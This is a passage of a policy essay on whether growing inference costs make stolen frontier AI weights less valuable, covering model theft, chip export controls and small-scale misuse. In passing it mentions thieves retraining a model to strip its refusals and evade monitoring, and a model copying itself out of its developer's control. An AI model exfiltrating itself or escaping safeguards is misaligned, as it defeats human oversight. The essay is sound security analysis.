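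Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to limit the computing power used in training runs. Such limits work only if training still matters, so MIRI has a stake in the answer. But the finding about the two OpenAI models is hard to dismiss, and that finding and the steady rise in scores make a real plateau unlikely as of late 2026.

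These results also show that the fraction *T* ÷ (*T* + *I*) is incomplete, because it treats the running cost as fixed. If better weights reach the same score with a fourteenth of the tokens, stealing them reduces the running cost as well as removing the training cost. The running cost probably falls less than fourteenfold, because a model with less training is often smaller and cheaper per token. Still, someone who expects a very large inference bill has a strong reason to want the most efficient model. On that view, growth in inference makes good weights more valuable to a large user.

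In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and running costs can't come to dominate through ever longer reasoning if the reasoning stops helping. But that number has risen on most of the tests, and Ord's factor of 100 is not excessive. He says OpenAI showed o3, one of o1's successors, using 10,000 times more computing power than the company's smallest reasoning model. He told 80,000 Hours that in one early demonstration, o3 wrote as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

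### Inference that ends up in the weights

The other premise is that the extra inference happens when someone uses the model, so a thief has to pay for it again. But a developer can also use inference during training, by letting an existing model reason at length, keeping the best results, and training a new model to produce results of that quality directly. The new model then needs less reasoning to do the same work, and anyone who copies it benefits from inference the developer has already paid for.

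Ord describes this possibility in the same paper and treats it as a separate scenario. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a system that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. The process had three steps:

1. The current network played thousands of games against itself, using a search through possible moves to play better than it could by intuition.
2. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen.
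3. The improved network guided the next round of searches, and the cycle began again.

After 40 days, the system had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the final network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional player. A thief who took only that network could have run it at that level with hardly any computing power, but would have had to pay for the search to get the other 2,130 points.

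The effect on the value of stolen weights can be large. In the earlier case, training costs $1 billion and the thief expects to spend $100 billion on inference, so theft saves one percent of the total cost. If the developer spends another $10 billion on inference to create training data, and the resulting model does the same tasks with a tenth of the reasoning, training costs $11 billion and the thief's inference costs $10 billion. Theft then saves 52 percent.

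It is harder to establish whether companies are doing this with language models on a large scale. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. He also gives reasons for doubt. The process may stop helping after a few rounds or need ever larger models, and by October 2025 no company had visibly made it work for language models the way it had worked for Go. Ruiloba Portilla found the conditions for it in place, because companies are choosing smaller models trained on more data and the cost of running them is falling steeply. Both make it cheaper to produce long reasoning for training. He called the evidence circumstantial, since no one can tell from the data what companies do internally.

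A weaker version of the point doesn't depend on that evidence. A model cannot make good use of long reasoning until its developer has trained it to. Ord explained to 80,000 Hours that models become less coherent as their reasoning gets longer, and that companies need a lot of reinforcement learning to prevent this. He granted that this leaves "some advantage" in having the latest weights. The advantage may be considerable, because someone with an old model and a warehouse of chips can't make up for the missing training just by using a hundred times as much inference.

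### Use without restrictions

RAND's view of stolen weights is nearly the opposite of Ord's. In a 2024 study on protecting them, RAND warned that a theft would give an attacker the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the study, called the computing power needed for inference "negligible" compared with the training costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

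Nevo and Ord disagree less than these words suggest, because they have different amounts of use in mind. On Nevo's figures, a thief would have to generate 15.6 trillion tokens before inference cost as much as the $78 million spent on training GPT-4. If each task took 10,000 tokens, that would be about 1.6 billion tasks, or about 16 million with Ord's hundredfold increase. Under either assumption, the cost of inference is negligible for a thief with a thousand tasks, but not for one who wants to run a large business on the model.

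Another part of Nevo's case applies however little the thief uses the model. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor what customers ask. Someone who runs a copy on their own hardware escapes the monitoring and can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo concluded that almost nothing would then stop an attacker from abusing it.

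Running costs do little to reduce the value of stolen weights to someone who could have bought access instead. That person would steal the weights to use them in ways the developer would not allow. Higher running costs don't remove that reason, and they make bought access more expensive too, because customers also pay for inference, usually with the developer's profit on top.

Time also affects the two kinds of value differently. The interviewer asked whether stolen weights would lose their value once the next generation of models appeared. Nevo accepted that this mattered for economic competition between countries, though a theft might still give a country years of advantage. He was more concerned that someone would use a model to do "something terrible", and a model that can be used that way still can be after its developer releases a better one.

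Ord's argument is therefore strongest for thieves who want economic benefits on a large scale and weakest for those RAND worries about most. Ord concedes much of this with the few-tasks exception in the October version. But that exception fits badly with the idea that developers could relax their security as inference grows, because developers can't choose which kind of thief they will face.

Ord was unsure how well this argument applies to thieves with a great deal of computing power. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said they might turn even modest weights into "something amazing", but could perhaps have trained a model of their own instead.

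### Large files

Ord's argument is easy to confuse with a separate one about the size of the weights, which the AI policy researcher Brundage makes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Replying to people who think that AI companies can't protect their systems from the most capable states, Brundage agrees that protecting everything would be too costly, but considers the weights realistic to protect. This is partly because the files are so big and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Even most of the developer's own researchers can work without it. A company can therefore design its data centres to let questions and answers through easily without letting the weights out.

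Brundage's barrier makes the weights harder to steal, whereas Ord's argument concerns what they are worth after a theft. The barrier no longer matters once a copy has been stolen, which is when the running cost begins to matter. A barrier against theft also works against every kind of thief, including one who wants the model for a single task.

Size and running cost don't have to rise together, either, since a relatively small model can be very expensive to use if it reasons at great length. If companies improve their models through inference instead of size, as in Ord's scenario, the files stop growing and so does the advantage that Brundage describes. Ruiloba Portilla found that the ratio of models' actual size to the size that would make the best use of their training budget has been falling by about half every 15 months.

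Growth in inference makes large-scale use of a model more expensive, but it may also make theft easier by creating more places to steal from. Training works best with the chips in one location, but Ord notes that companies can spread inference across many data centres. Each group of chips that serves customers needs access to the weights, so a company with dozens of inference sites has more copies to guard than one that keeps its model in a single place.

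Brundage observes that most computing hardware is used to run models rather than train them, but still concludes that "it does matter who has the most capable weights". Running a model requires both hardware and weights, and a shortage of hardware doesn't justify giving away the weights.

### How security frameworks treat running costs

Nuclear regulations include an exemption for fuel above 100 rem per hour because the radiation is itself a barrier to theft. The AI frameworks that RAND and Anthropic have published contain no similar exemption for models that are expensive to run.

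RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker, up to the leading states. In its statement of scope, RAND mentions the computing power for inference only as something an attacker would need. RAND allows developers to match security to the risk a model poses, and somebody could argue that high running costs reduce that risk, but RAND's reasons for protecting a model concern what the model can do.

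In a July 2026 study, RAND extended the approach from weights to research secrets, keeping the same basis of five levels for five classes of attacker. RAND calls the framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". A developer can use it to find out what would stop a given attacker, but it doesn't specify which attackers to plan for.

RAND has also moved towards stronger protection for the computers that run models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites at Security Level 5, the highest level, to protect trained models from the most advanced states. The design includes one-way data links and strict separation between parts of the system. If growth in inference made weights less worth guarding, one would expect RAND to move towards weaker protection.

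Anthropic's voluntary safety policy bases its recommendations on what a model can do and who might misuse it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, has no clause that relaxes security for a model that is expensive to run. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends security at roughly RAND's Level 4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. This recommendation is aimed at well-resourced teams, for example those with millions of dollars. A team with that budget could afford the hardware for a trillion-parameter model several times over.

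Running costs do affect one threshold in the July version, the one for automated research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of five. The February version had no cost condition. Crossing the threshold triggers a recommendation for security strong enough to stop even leading states from causing a catastrophe by stealing the weights. A model that could do all the research, but at ten times the cost of the staff, would not meet this test, so its expense could delay the recommendation.

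That condition is the closest either framework comes to giving credit for running costs, and it is narrow. It compares the cost of running the model with the salaries of Anthropic's own researchers, not with what a thief could afford, and it does not apply to the biological weapons threshold. Even an expensive model would cross the research threshold if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. The condition is a reasonable measure of when automated research will change the pace of progress, but it would be a poor measure of how much a theft matters, because a rival government might pay ten times a researcher's salary for work that its own scientists could not do.

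## A rival state with too few chips

A government that steals a frontier model can usually pay to run it, but it may not be able to buy enough chips. China is the best-documented case. Chinese companies already train and run strong models, so they would know how to use a stolen one. But since October 2022, the United States has restricted which chips they can buy. Whether the shortage would stop China from using stolen weights depends on how many chips it has and how many each use needs.

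### How many chips China has

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia GPU. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, one H100-equivalent is 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, on paper. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips from every source he could find, mostly through 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
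|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The world total is about 20 million, so China has about 14 percent. Zakaria was confident only that the Chinese figure is right to within a factor of ten. In the demand-side companion to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million, starting from the work that Chinese AI companies do instead of from chip sales. He warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

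Some lower figures come from narrower counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips come to 5.8 percent, so the two sources nearly agree on the chips they both count. They differ more on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents in smuggled chips, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million.

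Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave a much higher figure, putting China at 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States at 46 percent, a ratio of about two to one (Li 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) gives the United States a lead of nine to one in computing power for AI. Wu's figures may include ordinary servers, which would explain much of the difference. For AI chips alone, the evidence fits a Chinese share of roughly 10 to 15 percent.

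### How many copies those chips could run

About 1.8 million of ChinaTalk's H100-equivalents are inside China. These matter most here, since a state would be reluctant to load stolen weights onto machines that a foreign company controls. An estimate of how many copies of a model they could run needs four assumptions:

- The model has 3 trillion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives this size for GLM-5.5, a flagship model that the Chinese company Z.AI is planning.
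- Each parameter takes 8 bits, so the weights fill 3,000 gigabytes.
- Each H100-equivalent is a real H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A group of 64 can then hold the weights with about 2,100 gigabytes to spare.
- Each group works on 100 tasks at once, with about 21 gigabytes of spare memory for each. Every task in progress counts as one working copy.

The estimate is then:

copies = chips ÷ 64 × 100

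| Share of the chips inside China | H100-equivalents | Groups of 64 | Copies working at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 28 | 2,800 |
| 1% | 18,000 | 280 | 28,000 |
| 10% | 180,000 | 2,800 | 280,000 |
| 50% | 900,000 | 14,000 | 1.4 million |

The last column could easily be several times too high or too low, because the number of tasks a group can handle depends on the model's design and how long it reasons. If each task needed a hundred times as much reasoning, as in Ord's scenario, 28,000 copies would finish as much work as 280 do now. Chinese chips may also run slower than their rated speed.

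Counting in H100-equivalents instead understates the value of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, for running models. The H20 does arithmetic slowly, so the 1.5 million that China bought count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But it moves data in and out of memory quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running models. Counting each H20 as a full H100 would raise the total inside China from 1.8 million to 3.1 million H100-equivalents.

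### What a state would do with a stolen model

The most detailed list of motives is Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that its author calls hastily written. The last column of this table adds an assessment of how much a shortage of chips would matter for each motive:

| Motive | Banerjee's view | Effect of a chip shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access to the model | Unprofitable, because the developer can charge less | Severe |
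| Learn how the developer does its research | The weights reveal little beyond the architecture | Slight |
| Remove the safeguards and misuse the model | Feasible through retraining | Depends on the misuse |
| Sell the weights to another state | A buyer might pay over $100 million, but the value is doubtful | None for the seller |
| Use a model before its release | Valuable if it speeds up AI research | Moderate |
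| Publish the weights | Very unlikely for ideological hackers, unlikely for a state | None |

Banerjee also includes a model that steals itself, which is not a state's motive.

Selling access to a stolen model takes a huge number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half of them to serve around a billion people. Matching that would take almost half of the chips inside China, and Chinese companies already need those chips for their own customers. Banerjee gives Russia as an example of a state that couldn't compete on price, because it lacks both the chips and the economies of scale. The price argument is weaker for China, which is much closer to having both. But a public service would expose the thief. Banerjee notes that a developer could train a model to react to a secret phrase,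 then check whether a suspicious service reacts the same way.

Intelligence work and cyber operations need far fewer chips. A campaign that used ten copies of the model against each of a hundred targets would need 1,000 copies, which would run on 640 chips, less than 0.04 percent of those inside China. Analysts could manage with a similar number if they wanted a model to read captured documents or translate intercepted calls.

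Mass surveillance is different because the work grows with the population. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, 28,000 copies write about 120 billion tokens a day. If a short summary takes 130 tokens, that is enough to summarize about 930 million messages a day, less than one for each person in China. A state would soon run out of chips if it used a frontier model to read every message, but it could use a smaller model to pick out the few worth closer attention.

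Banerjee's list leaves out a motive that fits China's present situation, which is stealing a model in order to distill it. Distillation means training a model on answers from a more capable one, and Chinese companies have kept up partly by doing this. The Business Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing it, and that their safeguards are part of the reason GLM-5.5 is late. A company with the stolen weights could produce the answers without going through the developer's service. That would take a lot of inference, but only once for each new model. The company could then serve its customers with a model designed for the chips it has.

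### Why an unreleased model is worth most

A government has less need to steal a model that has been released, because it can often buy access and open-weight models with similar abilities tend to follow. Banerjee argues that if those models are only a couple of months behind, the stolen weights add little. Nobody outside the developer can buy access to an unreleased model, so a thief gets something that no rival customer has.

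The larger reason is research. AI companies use their newest models internally to develop the next ones, sometimes before releasing them to the public. Banerjee imagines OpenAI using a model internally that makes its AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research in the same way, and might overtake OpenAI rather than just catch up.

Fewer chips would slow that research, but not proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that at equal capability this makes its research about 1.9 times faster. The speedup is smaller than the computing advantage because experiments can't all run at once, as researchers often need the result of one before they know what to try next.

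Parrack's two numbers fit a simple rule in which research speed grows with the square root of computing power:

√3.5 ≈ 1.9

Under this square-root rule, a laboratory with a ninth of its rival's chips would work at a third of its rival's speed. That is a serious handicap, but a laboratory that had been using a much weaker model would still gain a lot from the theft. The rule is only an approximation, and it might fail in a field where progress depends mainly on very large experiments. A laboratory can use a stolen model to generate ideas for such experiments and program them, but it needs additional chips to run them.

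Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, expects progress to accelerate once AI models do much of the research on their successors. A setback of only weeks or months at that point could mean falling behind permanently. Thiergart was talking mainly about sabotage, but by the same reasoning, an early copy of a model that can do this research is more valuable than a copy of a better model a year later. A state that could keep only a few thousand copies running would have good reason to use them on research and leave other work to weaker models.

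Thiergart also warns about the theft of research methods, which may be only a few lines of code. A shortage of chips gives little protection here, because a more efficient method lets the thief do more with the same hardware. Banerjee thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of these methods too.

### A barrier that governments can raise or lower

Most thieves could run a stolen model if they had enough money, but export controls also limit how many chips a rival state can buy. A state that can afford a million chips may find nobody who can legally sell them to it, so the US government partly decides how many copies of a stolen American model a rival can run.

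The controls have had gaps from the beginning. After the first restrictions in October 2022, Nvidia sold China two chips with slower chip-to-chip links, until the government restricted those as well a year later. Nvidia then sold the H20 until April 2025. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that export controls slow China down but "do not create absolute barriers". The controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run, because a country short of chips can still gather enough for one important project. Running a stolen model for a few government purposes is an even smaller project than a training run.

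Chinese companies could also get around the limits on chip shipments by renting Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia and using them remotely. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 aims to close this gap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already providing such computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia,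 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is based in the United States.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s at one site or a set of linked sites. On the assumptions above, 760 chips could run about 1,100 copies of a 3-trillion-parameter model. The government's limit would hinder large commercial projects but still allow roughly the number of copies that a cyber campaign might use.

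If the rule cut off all rented chips, it would remove more than a third of ChinaTalk's total for China and leave the country with about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power. That would greatly reduce what Chinese companies can offer their customers, but it would do much less to limit secret use of stolen weights, which a state would probably run on chips inside its own borders.

The same rule repealed most of a January 2025 rule that would have put export controls on some model weights. The Trump administration had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the earlier rule. A thief would have ignored such controls, but US policy now relies more heavily on controlling chips.

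A barrier set by policy can also disappear quickly. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, a much faster chip than the H20, to China. Nobody can change how fast the caesium in spent fuel decays, but a government can grant an export licence at any time. An AI company that relied on a rival's shortage of chips would depend on governments to keep the restrictions in place.

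### What the new rule has done to Moonshot

Within days of the announcement, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, dropped an agreement to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer. Z.AI may have to delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

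These reports are good evidence that the controls slow down companies that build their own models, but weaker evidence about stolen weights, because a thief doesn't have to train the model. If anything, a laboratory that can release a flagship model only once a year has more to gain from stealing another laboratory's.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot wanted European chips mainly for inference. A shortage of inference chips would limit a stolen model just as it limits Moonshot's own, at least if Moonshot tried to offer the stolen model to millions of people.

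Some evidence also suggests that companies can get chips inside China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States bans from sale in China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server holds the usual eight chips, two servers have enough memory for a 3-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, so the whole order could hold 16 copies of the weights. Although small for a leading AI company, an order of this size would be ample for an intelligence agency.

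### Chips that the controls don't reach

China makes about a third of its own chip supply. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei alone has provided 700,000 H100-equivalents, and according to Epoch AI, it overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Domestic chips are still a poor substitute at the largest scale. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. But the site is one of the largest AI sites in China, and a stolen model would need only a small part of its computing power.

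Existing stocks are another weakness, because export controls restrict only new purchases. The H20s that China bought before April 2025 will keep working for years. Some chips will burn out, and Nvidia won't repair smuggled clusters, so the stock will shrink without replacements. But a state could reserve its most reliable chips for its most important work.

A state can also divert chips from other uses. One percent of the chips inside China could run about 28,000 copies of the model, and the companies that gave up those chips would hardly be affected. Diverting half would mean shutting down much of the country's own AI industry to run someone else's model. The disruption therefore grows with the scale of the use, and is smallest for the secret uses that other governments fear most.

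Better model design also weakens the barrier. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said it matches models three to four times as large. At 8 bits, GLM-5.4 fits in the memory of ten H100s. If an American developer achieved the same savings, its models would be cheaper for everyone to run, including anyone who stole them.

### Forecasts of a theft

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and brings its AI companies together in a national programme. In February 2027 it steals the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased model that has tripled the pace of its developer's research on algorithms. The theft narrows the gap, but with far fewer chips, the Chinese programme is still about two months behind later that year.

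The story is a forecast, and as of December 2026 its date for the theft has not arrived. Its estimate of China's chips has held up well, since ChinaTalk's figure is 14 percent and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies about 10 percent. Chinese AI companies have not merged on the story's timetable. In November 2026, Moonshot and Z.AI were still separate, each looking for chips and planning its own flagship model. A divided industry would take longer to make use of stolen weights than the programme in the story, though a state agency could run them without a merger.

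Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 that depend on how much computing power China can get. In the worse one, authoritarian governments catch up with or overtake the United States "on the back of American compute". Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, and its scenarios are partly an argument for the stricter controls it favours.

Parrack's analysis makes the limits of a theft clearest. He thinks that stolen weights could wipe out much of the American lead in models overnight, but the United States would still have nine times as many chips and could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces. The gap could be wider still if China used half of its chips for research and the United States matched that amount:

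(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

The United States would then have 17 times as much computing power left for everything else. This advantage is the strongest argument for treating chips as a barrier, because it remains after the weights have been stolen. The argument is most convincing where the outcome depends on how many AIs each country can run, as in replacing office workers or operating factories. Parrack applies it to security too, arguing that the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. That is less convincing, because an attacker can concentrate on one neglected computer system while the defenders have to protect every system.

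To prevent a state from using a stolen model at all, chip controls would have to leave it with only a few dozen suitable chips. Even if ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China were a thousand times too high, the remaining 1,800 could run about 2,800 copies of the model. A shortage of chips limits how widely China could use stolen weights, which is a real constraint on its economy and armed forces. It would not stop an intelligence agency from using them, and it would slow a research laboratory without making the theft pointless.

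## Small groups and escaped models that need little computing power

Computing power is a weak barrier against attackers who want only a little from a stolen model. A terrorist group may want a few hundred answers about a weapon, and a gang of fraudsters may want to deceive a few thousand people. These attackers still have to meet the entry cost, but their running cost is so small that it does little to deter them, just as radiation does little to deter suicidal thieves. A model that copies itself out of its developer's control is a different case, because it has to find its own computing power and needs more with every copy.

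### One server for a week

A small group doesn't have to buy hardware, because cloud companies rent it by the hour. One server with eight H200 chips can hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, and renting it for a week comes to 8 × 168 = 1,344 GPU-hours. The table uses the list prices that Nebius, a cloud company, introduced on October 1, 2026, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*:

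| Server | Memory | Precision at which the model fits | Price per GPU-hour | Cost for a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 4 bits | $4.50 | $6,048 |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 8 bits | $5.40 | $7,258 |
| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 16 bits | $9.50 | $12,768 |

Rental prices vary between companies and from week to week. Renting a B300 cost $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the last row would come to about $14,600.

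The H200 server has 128 gigabytes of memory left after loading the weights. If each task needs about 21 gigabytes, as in the estimate for China, the server can run six at once. At 50 tokens a second per task, it would generate about 180 million tokens in a week. That is enough for 180 hard problems at a million tokens each, at a cost of about $40 per problem.

Serving many users costs far more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $960 million a week. Some of that pays for research and training, but if half goes to serving users, as in 2025, OpenAI's weekly spending on them is about 66,000 times the weekly rent for the H200 server.

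*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues instead that if frontier models become very expensive to run, terrorists who steal one will struggle to pay for much output. That could be true of the model Ord imagined at $10,000 an hour, which would cost $1.68 million to run for a week. But ten hours, which would cost $100,000, might be enough for a group with a few well-chosen questions. At late 2026 prices, a group would need a few thousand dollars to run a stolen model.

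Most small groups would find it much harder to steal the weights than to pay for the server. But if someone else steals the weights and they leak, the only barrier left for these groups is the cost of running the model.

### "Small models, big threats"

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates of how much computing power low-volume misuse takes. Puri, a RAND researcher, argues that policies aimed at large models leave serious gaps, because small models can already do a lot of harm. Small models here are those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on consumer hardware.

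The study starts with more than 5,000 open-weight models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each model's score is its average on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. For each of several score levels, Puri tracked the 25th percentile of size among the models that exceeded it. The size needed to score 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year, and the overall fall was more than tenfold, according to the abstract.

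The tenfold fall shows only how quickly small models caught up with mediocre ones, because the best model on the leaderboard scored just 52 percent. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on such tests. The study is dated January 2026, but its data are fairly old. Puri consulted many of its web sources in May 2025, so the year in question probably ended around then.

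Puri then estimated the computing power behind four kinds of harm, basing the size of each on real cases:

| Harm | Output simulated | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud against a company | 2,500 to 25,000 emails | 15 to 30 days |
| Political disinformation by a network of fake accounts | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Fake nude images used for extortion | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
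| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | One spoken reply | 1 to 2 seconds |

To get the estimates, Puri measured how much calculation and memory traffic an older Nvidia chip, the V100, needed to produce text, images and speech. Puri then ran simulations that varied the model size, text length and number of items. For each harm, most of the estimated range was within the capacity of a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten V100s would exceed the highest estimate for every harm, and Puri says such a cluster would cost "mere thousands of dollars" second-hand.

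A rough calculation supports the estimate for disinformation. If 75,000 posts average 75 tokens each, they total about 5.6 million tokens, and one copy of a model writing 50 tokens a second would produce them in about 31 hours. The voice fraud involves much less text, but the chip has to be fast enough to keep up a conversation.

The main assumption is that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job. Puri concedes that this is "not totally proven". In one supporting experiment, open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In other studies, people recognised fake images and voices from small models only about 60 percent of the time.

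The estimates also cover only part of each crime. The email simulation assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts, and the voice simulation leaves out training the model on a particular person's voice. Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for tasks missing from the simulations. This may cover the missing computation, but more chips won't help a fraudster collect the money.

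Puri argues that regulators can't solve the problem by lowering their limits on computing power, because ordinary work would exceed them too. According to the study, five common business and research uses each need more computing power than any of the harms. Its figures don't seem to support this for every use. By its estimate, a day of screening email for fraud at a company with 1,000 staff takes 100 to 1,000 trillion operations. The disinformation campaign would need roughly 10,000 to 600,000 trillion, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter for each token. But the broader point holds, because predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 trillion operations. A limit low enough to stop the campaign would therefore also stop a good deal of biology research.

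Another objection is that limits on computing power at least stop attackers from working on a large scale. Puri accepts this for mass surveillance and swarms of drones, where more computing power means more harm. For disinformation, the study notes that its simulated campaign is about as large as a real one during the Brexit debate, which it says is thought to have influenced the result. This is weak evidence of harm, since a campaign of that size might have changed few votes. The case that a small operation can do serious harm is stronger for a group that wants to design a dangerous pathogen, because one good design could be enough.

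Nobody needs to steal a frontier model to cause the four harms in the table, since open-weight models can produce the same output for free. The study is relevant to stolen weights because it shows how little computing power a harmful campaign may need. Stealing a frontier model makes sense for the few tasks that smaller models can't do, and running one requires at least one or two servers instead of a desktop computer.

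### Customer checks

Cloud companies could refuse to rent hardware to dangerous customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to make American providers identify their foreign customers, a practice banks call "know your customer". The providers would also have had to report transactions that could help a foreigner train a large AI model with possible uses in cyberattacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). In March 2025 the AI policy database AGORA still listed the proposal as not enacted, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

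Even if the department had adopted the rule, it would have done little about stolen weights. A thief doesn't need to train a model, so the duty to report training wouldn't have applied, and the identity checks would not have covered Americans.

Other proposals start at a scale far above one server. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require cloud companies to verify customers who exceed set amounts of computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on uses that would occupy thousands of advanced chips for months. Eight chips for a week is less than a thousandth of that. According to the paper, checking small-scale use could mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware, although two of its methods might work for small deployments of frontier models.

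*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies add up what each customer uses:

operations = chip's peak speed × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips

Eight H100s running at full speed for a week perform about 10²² operations. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold a thousand times higher, 10²⁵, to decide which models pose a systemic risk, though it counts operations in training. Providers would report their totals twice a year, so a group that rented a server for a week could finish months before anyone read the report.

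The US export rule of November 2026 has a similar gap. Its threshold is about a hundred times the computing power of a server with eight H100s, and a criminal gang is unlikely to be one of the Chinese or other foreign companies the rule targets.

A government could lower the threshold and require an identity check for every rental of a large server. This would be a real obstacle for known terrorists and anyone who needs to stay anonymous. It would work less well against people with no record, because an identity check shows who is renting the server but not what they run on it. Running a trillion-parameter model is not suspicious in itself, since open-weight models of similar size are legal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes that a customer turned away by one provider can go to another, or to another country. Checks therefore work only if most providers carry them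 out.

A group that owns its hardware doesn't face these checks, but a server with eight H200s costs $320,000 to $420,000, according to a guide cited by IntuitionLabs. That is roughly fifty times a week's rent, so effective customer checks could raise the entry cost by that much for anyone they exclude. This might well stop a few fanatics with little money, but the server would be a minor expense for an organised crime group that makes millions from fraud.

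A shortage of GPUs can also be a barrier. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes rental GPUs in early 2026 as expensive and almost impossible to find. This is a serious problem for a company that needs thousands of chips at once, but a group that needs eight can wait for some to become available or outbid another customer.

### The skill to run a large model

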